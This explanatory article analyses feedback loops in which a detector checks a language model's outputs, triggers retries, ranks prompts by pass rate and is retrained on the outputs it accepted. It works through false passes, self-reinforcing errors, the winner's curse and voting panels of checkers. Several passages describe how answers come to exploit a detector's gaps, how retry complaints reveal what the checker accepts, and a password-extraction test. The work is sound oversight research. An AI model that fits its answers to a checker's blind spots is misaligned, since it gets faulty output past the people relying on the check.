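# Feedback loops that re-prompt a model after a flagged output and retrain the detector on accepted outputs: how they improve, drift and reinforce their own errors

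## What is this kind of feedback loop, and what are its parts?

A language model writes text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. The same prompt can produce both good and bad answers, so many operators use a second program to check each answer before users see it. This program either lets the answer through or sends the prompt back to the model for another try. Operators can also use the results of these checks to keep the prompts whose answers pass most often, and they can train the checking program on the answers it let through. This makes the system a feedback loop, because the results of the checks affect the answers, the prompts and eventually the checking program itself.

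In this kind of feedback loop, the language model is the *generator* and the program that checks its outputs is the *detector*, which engineers also call a validator, verifier, judge or guardrail. A detector may be a few lines of code that test the format of a date, a small trained classifier, or another language model instructed to look for mistakes. The detector raises a *flag* when it classifies an output as faulty. An *accepted output* is one that the detector passed, even if it contains a mistake.

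### One question, followed through the loop

Suppose a property company runs a system that answers its employees' questions about contracts. An employee asks how much notice the company must give to end a warehouse lease. Clause 14 of the lease requires ninety days, but an amendment signed two years later and stored in a separate file cut the period to sixty.

The system retrieves passages of the lease and adds them to its standing prompt together with the question. The generator answers "thirty days". The detector compares the answer with the retrieved text, finds nothing about thirty days and flags it. The system then *re-prompts* the generator, meaning it asks again. It could repeat or reword the prompt, but here it adds the failed answer and a note that no clause supports it. The generator now answers "ninety days" and cites clause 14. The detector finds the clause and passes the answer.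 The employee receives the answer, and the system stores it with the question and the verdict.

The correct answer was sixty. The retry replaced one error with another that is harder to notice because it comes with a real citation.

A few days later, the operator compares two standing prompts, one for a short answer with a single citation and one that instructs the generator to look for amendments and explain any conflict between documents. Short answers are easy to match to a clause and pass more often, so the operator makes the short prompt the default. Some weeks after that, the operator retrains the detector on the stored answers, including "ninety days, clause 14" as an example of a sound answer.

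The same loop also caught the "thirty days" error, and it may catch thousands like it. Whether the loop helps or harms overall depends on how often it has each effect.

### Three loops at three speeds

The story contains three loops, and they differ in what they change.

| Loop | Typical period | What it changes | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: retries within a request | Seconds | The answer, and the prompt for that one request | Generator, standing prompt, detector |
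| Middle: choice of prompts | Days | The standing prompt | Generator, detector |
| Slow: retraining | Weeks | The detector | Usually the generator |

The detector stays fixed in the fast and middle loops. It may be a poor detector, and answers may come to exploit its gaps, but those gaps don't change. The slow loop changes the detector by retraining it. If the pass rate rises afterward, the answers may have improved or the detector may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

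### The four verdicts

An answer is sound or faulty, and the detector passes it or flags it:

| | Sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector passes it** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Detector flags it** | False alarm | Correct flag |

The *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the detector passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Neither rate gives the share of accepted outputs that are faulty, which is what matters to a user and to anyone who plans to train on the store.

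*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail for company use on a set of synthetic business scenarios. The reported rates imply 22 unsafe cases and 28 safe ones. The guardrail missed 7 of the unsafe cases, a miss rate of 32%. It also flagged 22 of the safe cases, a false alarm rate of 79%, which the paper describes as a deliberate preference for over-blocking. It therefore let through 13 cases, 7 of them unsafe. If an operator stored those 13 as examples of safe material, more than half of the resulting training set would be mislabelled as safe, even though the guardrail had caught two thirds of the unsafe cases. The same calculation applies to ordinary use, but the proportion will differ because the test set is tiny and about half of it is unsafe, a far higher share than most systems would meet.

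Two research literatures use "false positive" in opposite senses. In work on detecting faults, as in medical testing, a positive result means the test found what it was looking for, so a false positive is a false alarm. Desai and colleagues use the term this way. In work on verifiers, which check solutions to mathematics or programming problems, a positive result means the verifier judged the solution correct, so a false positive is a faulty solution that got through. A claim to have halved false positives could therefore mean fewer needless retries or fewer errors delivered to users. The terms "false alarm" and "false pass" avoid this ambiguity.

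### Labels, drift and self-reinforcement

The operator needs labeled examples to retrain the detector. A *self-label*, or pseudo-label, comes from the detector's own verdict, as when the lease answer is labeled sound because the detector passed it. An *outside label* comes from a source independent of the detector, such as a lawyer who reads the lease or the landlord's reply to the notice.

Running code can also supply one. In the talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023), a co-founder of the software company Guardrails AI, recommends grounding checks in an external system where possible, for example by executing a generated database query in a sandbox that holds the real database. A query can run without error and still answer the wrong question. But the test's mistakes do not originate in the detector, so training the detector on the results does not simply reinforce its own judgments.

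An operator should distinguish several kinds of *drift*, or change over time. The inputs can drift, as when the property company buys a hotel chain and employees start asking about franchise agreements. The outputs can drift while the inputs stay the same. Rajpal, for example, describes prompts that became less effective after the underlying model changed. What the detector passes can also drift, and in a loop that retrains the detector, this may happen even if nothing outside the loop changes.

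*Self-reinforcement* occurs when an error produces training data that makes the same error more likely. In the lease example, the retrained detector may learn that a citation to the main contract is enough. It then passes more answers that overlook an amendment, those answers enter the store, and the next retraining strengthens this tendency.

Self-labels are attractive because outside labels are slow and expensive. If the contract system gives 5,000 answers a day and a lawyer needs five minutes to check each one, full review takes about 417 hours a day, or some fifty lawyers. Faults also change faster than people can write rules for them. *Good LLM Validation is Just Good Validation*, a post from Instructor, a Python library for checking model outputs, illustrates this with a filter that blocks the words "rob" and "steal". The filter passes a message saying that violence is acceptable as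 long as the witness is silenced, because the message contains neither word. A language model with a one-line instruction to reject objectionable statements flags the message and writes an explanation, which the system can reuse when it re-prompts. A detector that keeps up with new faults without waiting for annotators would be very useful if its verdicts were mostly right.

### The fast loop in working software

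Re-prompting after a failed check is an ordinary software feature. The software checks the model's output against a rule and, if the output breaks it, gives the model the output and the broken rule and has it generate again. Rajpal credits the idea to Alex Graveley, the creator of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Guardrails AI built an open-source library around this pattern.

Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven policies for handling a failed check, including re-asking, and a developer picks one for each check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows how the policies handle the output "damn you!" Under the re-ask policy, the generator receives a message that the text contains toxic words and tries again. The "fix" policy edits the text by rule and returns "you!", which is no longer toxic but is meaningless. Other policies drop the offending field, return nothing or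 stop with an error. Guardrails AI recommends stopping with an error for complex applications, because the developer can then handle each kind of failure differently.

According to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, the default for a check with no stated policy is to log the failure and deliver the output unchanged. A delivered output is therefore not always an accepted one, and an operator who builds a training set from delivered outputs could accidentally label flagged ones as sound.

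An output can pass a check without being accurate, even in the manuals' own examples. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial by the model developer Cohere and the Guardrails AI team, extracts data from a doctor's note about a rash on the "face & hair". The form accepts one body area from a list of four. The generator first returns "Face & Head", which is close to the note but not on the list, so the check flags it. The system sends back the error message, and the generator returns "Face". This passes, but the record no longer includes the rash on the scalp.

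Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* gives a starker example, in which the input lists the price of a pen as -5 but the check requires a price above zero. After a failure, the library adds the error message to the prompt and prompts the model again, up to three attempts in total. Because no faithful answer can pass, the developer ends up with either an error or a price that the source does not contain.

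The detector can also be more elaborate. Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* describes a loop that has several checker models vote on each answer and regenerates it until enough of them approve. Adding checkers can reduce the miss rate, but the detector still limits how well the loop works. As Rajpal notes in a talk, the loop can enforce a check's decisions but cannot make an inadequate check more accurate.

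### Systems that join two loops

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI guide, connects the fast loop to the middle one. Its system summarises sections of a drug-manufacturing document, and four graders score each summary. One checks for the exact chemical names, one checks for a length near 100 words, one measures similarity to the source, and the fourth, a language model, judges overall quality. A summary passes if three of the four graders approve or if the average score reaches 0.85. After a failure, another model rewrites the prompt and the system tries again, up to three times per section. The system carries the new prompt over to the next section, and at the end it is meant to keep the version with the highest cumulative score.

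The guide's sample run covers five sections, enough to show how the parts connect but not how well they work. On the first section, the system rejected a summary with an average score of 0.805 and later accepted one with 0.762 because it satisfied more graders. The winning prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections, while the two-sentence starting prompt scored 0.805 on the only section where it was used. These averages aren't directly comparable because they come from different sections, and comparing cumulative totals would favour whichever prompt ran most often. The final prompt was written for a summariser but forbids summarising. The graders are only part of the cause, because the instructions for rewriting prompts had already asked for no paraphrase and no omissions. The graders stay fixed throughout the run, so it doesn't include the slow loop.

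SafeGPT connects the fast loop to the slow one. When its classifiers flag a model's answer, the system rephrases it or regenerates it under additional constraints, and a human reviews the case only if that fails. User feedback then goes into periodic retraining. False alarms lead to new thresholds, and false passes lead to updated classifiers and new entries in the list of sensitive terms. Because these labels come from outside the system, the design is safer than one that trains on its own verdicts. Desai and colleagues state that feedback cuts false alarms by 34% a month, but their main experiments test the system without any retraining, and they say they did not evaluate long-term deployment. The paper shows that people design such systems, but it is weak evidence about the effects of retraining.

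A more recent guide, OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, comes closer to updating the detector within the loop. It collects human and model-written feedback on recorded runs of a financial analysis agent, automatically generates a test suite, and uses the suite as a gate on the agent's behaviour. However, the loop updates a set of tests rather than retraining a detector on the outputs it accepted.

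### Is there a documented system with all three loops?

Patent filings combine the same parts in other ways. Microsoft applied in April 2023 to patent a fast loop that scores an answer against outside sources, then revises and rescores it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Microsoft Filed Patent Application on Method for Eliminating Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations* (2024). *Saving Production Runs of a Function as Unit Test*, by Majid, Hawes and colleagues, also describes a fast loop, in which a failed validation test triggers a second prompt. The method in *Reducing hallucinations for generative text responses using a machine learning prompt ensemble*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), regenerates answers repeatedly using several prompts. The filing by Vinay, Dennis and Duncan describes a slow loop, in which an engine scores AI-written summaries and is fine-tuned on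 human feedback.

Bank of America's patent application of February 2024 covers more of the cycle. Prosecution Insights' *Intelligent Steward Platform for Validation of Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs* reproduces the examiner's decision on it. A "steward" model sorts outputs into acceptable, tolerable and non-acceptable, the system revises the non-acceptable ones, and user feedback updates the steward. The examiner rejected the claims as an obvious combination of earlier filings, and so considered it a small step from checking outputs to retraining the checker on feedback. The claims discussed in the decision do not include ranking prompts by pass rate.

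None of these filings or guides describes a system that retries flagged answers, ranks prompts by how often their answers pass, and retrains the detector on the answers it accepted. Such systems may well exist, in private use or in a filing with different wording, since each part is common and the parts are easy to combine. But no complete system is well documented in public, and nobody appears to have published measurements of one over time. Conclusions about the whole loop must therefore be inferred from studies of its parts, on the assumption that the parts behave together roughly as they do alone.

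## Does regenerating an answer until it passes make answers better?

Answers that pass a reasonable detector contain fewer faults than the generator's raw output because of the filtering, not the retries. If every retry is a fresh draw from the same generator, regenerating gives more people an answer but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are faulty. When some requests are harder than others, regenerating increases that share.

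### The share of faults among accepted answers

Three rates determine how many accepted answers are faulty: the generator's fault rate *p*, the detector's miss rate *m* and its false alarm rate *a*. An output is faulty and passes with probability *pm*. It is sound and passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). The share of faults among accepted outputs is therefore

*pm* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pm*).

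Suppose that *p* = 0.20, *m* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.05. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are faulty and the detector passes 20 of them. It also passes 760 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 780 accepted outputs, 20, or 2.6%, are faulty.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The generator produces one faulty output for every four sound ones, and the detector passes a faulty output about a tenth as often as a sound one (0.10 / 0.95). The accepted outputs therefore contain one faulty answer for every 38 sound ones. The detector affects these odds only through the ratio *m* / (1 − *a*), which a retry doesn't change.

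If the system regenerates the 220 flagged outputs and the rates stay the same, the detector accepts about 172 of the new ones, and again 2.6% of those are faulty. After a third attempt, only about 11 requests remain unanswered. With unlimited retries, all 1,000 people get an answer, and the number of faulty answers rises from 20 to about 26, but only because the system now answers everyone.

Let *s* be the chance that an output passes, and *pm* the chance that it is faulty and passes. Within *n* attempts, the loop accepts some output with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ and a faulty one with probability (*pm* / *s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ). The faulty share of accepted outputs is therefore *pm* / *s* for every *n*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same result for sound answers, showing that more attempts raise the chance of delivering one, but only up to the share of accepted outputs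 that are sound.

Retries are still useful, mainly because they make up for false alarms. Iyengar reanalysed a coding agent's attempts to fix real software issues, with a language model judging each fix. With one attempt per issue, filtering lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded correct fixes and the agent had no other attempts to replace them. With four or more attempts, fairly strict filtering was worthwhile.

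### When some requests are harder than others

The calculation above assumes that every request has the same fault rate. Suppose half of the requests are easy, with *p* = 0.02, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.38. The average is still 0.20, and 2.6% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt are still faulty. But the detector passes 93% of outputs on easy requests and only 63% on hard ones, so hard requests make up most of the retries.

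| Attempt | Hard requests among those still open | Faults among answers accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 85% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 97% | 5.8% |

If the system retries until every request has an answer, 0.2% of the easy requests and 6.1% of the hard ones end with a faulty answer. The average rises from 2.6% to 3.1%, even though the generator and detector are no worse, because the system keeps generating answers to hard requests until one passes.

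The effect is much larger for requests that the generator cannot answer, such as a question about a lease whose amendment is missing from the files. If 50 of 1,000 requests are like this and the detector misses 10% of faulty answers, about 5 faulty answers pass on the first attempt, about 33 pass within ten attempts, and all 50 eventually pass if retries are unlimited. Limiting retries therefore matters most when some requests may be impossible to answer.

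Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Many false passes in mathematics are lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning.

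Rao and colleagues also had two language models judge the accepted solutions. The models' rejection rates showed the same upward trend but were much lower than the experts'. In the hardest group, one model rejected 24% of solutions and the other 13%, while the experts rejected 49%. An operator who audits accepted answers with another model could therefore see the trend but badly underestimate its size.

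Retries also succeed on fewer requests than the average success rate implies, because requests differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of problems. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

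### How far can retries lift a weak generator?

A fixed detector also limits how much retries can help a weak generator. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests that check a solution's output against the expected one. Later versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the detector and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false pass is a solution that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones.

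In one task, for example, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its function also cut off everything after the decimal point, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The team sampled at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 1,000 from the weakest, Command Light, so that few tasks would lack a passing solution. On MBPP+ it sampled at least 50. After it removed tasks with unreliable or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks remained. With this many samples, the team could estimate each model's accuracy with unlimited retries, which equals the share of its accepted solutions that are correct.

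Weaker models had a larger share of faults among their accepted solutions, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not match a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. The formula explains why. If a weak generator has *p* = 0.60 and its detector has *m* = 0.10 and, as in this experiment, no false alarms, then 13% of its accepted outputs are faulty. A stronger generator that errs less than 13% of the time does better on its first attempt without a detector.

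The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests. When Stroebl and colleagues looked only at the tasks where more than a tenth of accepted solutions were faulty, about two in five of all tasks, the relationship was steeper. The limit therefore depends heavily on where the detector is weak, and an operator may gain more by fixing the checks for those tasks than by adding retries everywhere. The faulty solutions that passed were also worse in other ways. For example, they ignored instructions about naming and comments more often than sound solutions did.

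### How many attempts are worth making?

The same paper examines when an operator should stop generating new attempts. It assigns a benefit of 1 to a sound solution, a penalty to a false pass and zero to giving up. The analysis varied the penalty from 0 to 8, allowed up to 200 attempts on each HumanEval task, and averaged the result over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models shown, even though the analysis ignored computing time. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

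The reason is again the mixture of easy and hard tasks. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The detector misses a quarter of faults. With these values, 16% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are faulty, as are 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% on the third, and the share stays above half on later attempts.

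This gives a stopping rule. If a false pass does *c* times as much harm as a sound answer does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of faults among answers accepted on that attempt is below 1 / (1 + *c*). For *c* = 4 the limit is 20%, so the Llama example should stop after one attempt. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the share never rises above 6.1%, so retries are worthwhile unless a false pass does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a sound answer does good. The optimal number of attempts is therefore low when the detector is weak, errors are very harmful or a large group of requests is very hard, but not in general. The experiments also support this, since the share of faults rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

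### Later tests

The 2024 experiments used short programs, human-written tests and models that are now old. Two papers from 2026 extend them but also mostly use older or smaller generators.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, added random detector errors to recorded attempts by a small Llama model and counted a problem as solved only when the detector accepted a truly correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model eventually solved 99% with a perfect detector. This fell to 94.4% with a miss rate of 8% and a false alarm rate of 15%, and to 90.3% with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the model solved 63.1% at the highest miss rate, and allowing five attempts per question instead of three did not raise this. With a perfect detector, it had solved 87% by the fifth attempt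 and was still improving.

The order of attempts also matters when a fixed budget covers many problems. Meir and colleagues show that trying every problem once and then returning to the failures works better than finishing each problem before starting the next. This holds as long as the detector passes sound answers more often than faulty ones. This order speeds up progress but doesn't raise the best result that repeated attempts can reach.

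Iyengar repeated the HumanEval+ analysis with 17 models. The original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the 2024 paper, because the two use "false positives" for different measures. Iyengar reports the miss rate, which is the share of faulty solutions that pass, whereas the 2024 paper reports the share of accepted solutions that are faulty. A strong generator makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. If we assume that 90% of the weak model's solutions and 10% of the strong model's are faulty, these miss rates still leave the strong model with a smaller share of faults among its accepted solutions, about 3% compared with 12%.

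An operator who upgrades the generator therefore can't assume that the detector's old miss rate still applies. Adjusting the threshold may help if the detector gives a score, but unit tests only pass or fail, so they have no threshold to adjust. The stronger of two Llama models got more faulty answers past a fixed threshold for 16 of 19 scoring models, but the difference disappeared once Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator.

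### Can several checkers make false passes rare?

If the detector limits how much the loop can improve answers, a better detector should help. Watts and Sokol's voting loop uses a panel of identical language-model checkers as its detector and accepts an answer when at least a set number of them approve. The formula for accepted faults still applies, with the panel's error rates in place of a single checker's.

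If the checkers' errors are independent, those rates can fall very quickly. When each checker misses 10% of faults, the chance that three checkers all miss the same one is one in a thousand. Watts and Sokol estimate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer on one task and 160 times on another. They extrapolate from at most 100 sampled answers per task, which are too few to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in ten thousand answers.

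The proof also relies on the strong assumption that the answer with the highest approval rate, out of all those the generator might give, is safe. As the panel grows and the threshold rises with it, every other answer becomes rare among those accepted. If the answer with the highest approval rate is faulty, the same process selects it. According to the paper, nobody can fully guarantee that this answer is safe when the number of possible answers is enormous.

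A shared blind spot is less extreme and probably more common. Of 1,000 answers from the generator with a 20% fault rate, 200 are faulty. If one in twenty of those looks right to every checker, even a panel that catches all the other faults and never raises a false alarm will accept 10 faulty answers along with the 800 sound ones. About 1.2% of the accepted answers are then faulty, and adding more votes won't lower that share.

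The paper's own tests suggest that such blind spots matter. Each test used a single prompt and ran until the panel of six checkers had accepted 1,000 answers. On a mathematics problem where a user pushes for a wrong answer, the failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%. On a customer service task where a user tries to extract a password, it fell from 22% to 3.2%. The paper states that four of the six checkers had to approve an answer, but its formula gives the predicted rates it reports, 15.5% and 2.2%, only if the threshold is three. A threshold of four gives about 3.7% and 0.4%, so the threshold actually used is uncertain.

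On the password task, the generator produced 168 leaking answers, and the panel of six checkers passed 32 of them, or 19%. A single checker passed 18% in the earlier measurements, but that figure is based on only 11 leaking answers, so the comparison is rough. The panel thus missed about as large a share of leaks as one checker, and the vote mostly reduced false alarms, from about 5% to one in 969. On the mathematics problem, the panel roughly halved the miss rate.

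Iyengar found a similar split with eight language-model judges on larger sets of questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single judgment with the majority of nine randomly chosen ones brought no useful gain there, since it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 4.8 points.

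Majority voting helps when most checkers catch most faults and their errors are scattered, but it makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted when most checkers accept that same answer. An operator can tell which case applies by collecting several verdicts on each fault in a known set and counting how many faults most checkers accept.

If the checkers are copies of one model, a single longer check may work better than many quick ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the steps of difficult mathematical arguments, compared the two approaches. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its score, which combines accuracy on sound and faulty steps, from 59.7 to 70.9. Sampling many quick judgments from the same model brought no substantial gain.

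### Should the retry include the complaint?

The retries discussed so far have been blind, meaning that the system sends the original prompt again. Most retry software instead adds the failed answer and the problem the detector reported. In recent controlled experiments, blind retries usually did as well as retries with this feedback, or better.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, with up to eight retries per task under each of four conditions. In the first, the model retried blind. In the second, it saw its failed program and was told only that the program was wrong. The third added the test output, and the fourth also asked the model to diagnose the failure before rewriting. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

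| Retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program only | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Blind retries, in which the model doesn't see its failed program, did clearly better than retries that showed it at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size the differences were too small to be reliable, but blind retries used the fewest tokens. The likely cause is anchoring, since a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it instead of trying something else. Between 33% and 68% of retries that showed the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Showing the failed program hurt less for models whose first attempts were better, probably because staying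 close to a nearly correct program does less harm.

Much of the good reputation of informed retries comes from comparing them with no retry at all. Test feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over no retry, but blind retries raised it by more.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the effect of the failed answer from that of the complaint. The models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Li and Li gave each model four attempts at difficult problems it had already failed and counted how many it solved.

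| What the retry prompt added | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Including the model's own failed proof in the prompt made results worse. An unrelated failed proof did not have this effect, so prompt length does not explain it. For Qwen, adding the error message reversed most of the harm, but the result was no better than starting afresh. In a longer test with up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, Qwen succeeded in 63% of runs with fresh attempts and 45% with repair using error messages, though 11 problems are too few to establish that gap firmly. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 75% and 25%. Repair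 also took far more computation, since its prompts averaged over 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt.

Meir and colleagues likewise report that, in preliminary experiments, starting afresh worked better than showing the model its previous wrong answer. But these generators are small or medium-sized, so the result may not apply to the strongest models. Li and Li cite a 2026 study in which an agent built on frontier models did better by refining its proofs than by making repeated single attempts. That agent could search a library of theorems and managed what it kept from earlier attempts. If an operator wants to show the model the complaint about a failed answer, the Lean results suggest leaving the answer itself out of the prompt.

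### A complaint also describes the detector

A detector's complaint gives the generator information about both the task and the detector. Suppose the generator answers that a lease requires thirty days' notice, and the detector returns "No clause supports thirty days." This indicates that the answer is probably wrong, but it also reveals that the detector looks for a matching clause. The generator can respond by finding the right notice period or by citing any clause that looks suitable, and either response may pass.

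The Lean experiments show how useful information about a checker can be. Most of Qwen's gain from error messages came on 50 problems where its failed proof used syntax from an older version of the language, which the current checker rejects. It solved 8 of these when shown only the failed proof and 25 when also shown the error message. This information was harmless because any proof that satisfies the checker is valid, whereas an answer can pass a detector with gaps and still be faulty. Verma notes the related risk that a model could in principle have fitted its program to the test inputs quoted in the feedback, since the same tests scored the final program. Any such advantage was too small to put informed retries ahead.

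None of these experiments measured whether complaints raise a detector's miss rate, so the effect on the loop is an inference. A higher miss rate on retries would violate the formula's assumption that the miss rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose the complaint cuts the generator's fault rate on the retry from 20% to 10%, but also raises the detector's miss rate from 10% to 30% because the remaining faults now take a form the detector tends to accept. The detector then accepts 88.5% of retries instead of 78%, and 3.4% of the accepted answers are faulty instead of 2.6%, even though the generator's answers are better on average.

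An operator can't tell from a higher pass rate alone whether the answers improved. To check, the operator could resend some flagged requests without the detector's complaint and others with it, then have an expert check a sample of the accepted answers from each group. This test would be more important in a loop with many rounds, because each new complaint gives the generator more information about what the detector accepts.

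## What happens when prompts are ranked by the detector's verdicts?

A prompt that produces better answers usually passes more often, so ranking prompts by pass rate can improve a system. But a prompt can also rank first because it was lucky in the test, or because the detector tends to miss the kind of faults its answers have. Testing on more cases reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help the detector catch those faults. Choosing a bad prompt also does more damage than a bad retry, because the winning prompt affects every later answer.

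### How automatic prompt selection works

The property company compared two prompts that people had written. A prompt optimiser automates this process by writing variants of the current prompt, running each on a set of test cases, scoring the outputs, keeping the best variant and starting again from there.

GEPA, a current method introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training cases. A language model reads the outputs, the scores and any comments, such as a compiler's error messages, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same cases, GEPA runs it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. Sometimes GEPA revises prompts that did best on individual cases instead of the current leader, which keeps the search from getting stuck. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average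 on the validation set. MIPROv2, an older optimiser, instead writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them.

These methods work with any score. An operator who has known answers can compare the outputs with them, and one who doesn't can use the detector's verdicts. Kwatra and colleagues use verdicts, connecting GEPA to the four graders from their retry loop. Their code also uses the first tenth of the data for validation without removing it from the training set, so it picks the winning prompt by scores on cases that the optimiser may already have used to write that prompt.

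### How much of the winner's score is luck?

Suppose an operator tests 20 prompts on 50 cases each, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 80%. The measured rates will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked prompt will appear to pass about 90% of the time. On new cases it will pass 80%, like the others. With 500 cases per prompt, the top-ranked prompt would appear to pass about 83%.

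A better prompt can also miss first place by chance. If one of the 20 had a true pass rate of 85%, it would rank first on the 50-case test only about one time in five.

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that picking the highest of several noisy scores is enough to cause it. The generator doesn't have to learn anything about the test cases.

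When prompts do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If the prompts' true pass rates and the test's errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations *s* and *e*, the real share of the lead is on average *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). With *s* = 3 points and 50 cases, this is about a fifth, so a winner that scores 10 points above the average prompt is really about 2 points better. With 500 cases, about three quarters of the lead is real.

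Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in working optimisers. Small Qwen models rewrote their own prompts for up to 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, and the system kept the best rewrite if it beat the current prompt. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang scored the prompts against known answers, so a biased detector played no part. They also scored the prompts on 600 cases that the loop never used.

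When the loop chose prompts on 16 cases, the final prompt's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on unseen cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the prompt they would replace.

The table shows what happened when they ran GEPA with a newer generator and 16 validation cases.

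| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on validation cases | Gain on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | Simple | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Bank requests | Simple | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | Simple | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Question types | Already optimised | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Bank requests | Already optimised | 25.0 | 4.1 |

When optimization started from the simple prompts, using 256 validation cases brought the reported gain within 3 points of the real gain. But GEPA's final prompts were no better, even with a larger budget, because testing each prompt on more cases left less of the budget for trying new ones. MIPROv2 did benefit from the extra cases, and its real gain on question types rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

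*PACE* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting changes, after finding that 30% to 100% of the changes that small Qwen models accepted under the simple keep-if-better rule brought no improvement on a larger set of cases. Hu and Tang tried other strict rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat the simple one. On question types, a standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it rejected good changes along with bad ones. They recommend scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 cases not used for selection. This removes the overstatement on average, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

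### When more testing makes the choice worse

Now suppose the operator has unlimited test cases, so chance doesn't affect the results. 20% of prompt A's answers are faulty, and the detector misses a tenth of those. 25% of prompt B's answers are faulty, and the detector misses half of those. It flags 5% of the sound answers from each prompt.

| Of 1,000 outputs | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
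| Sound | 800 | 750 |
| Sound and accepted | 760 | 713 |
| Faulty and accepted | 20 | 125 |
| Pass rate | 78% | 84% |
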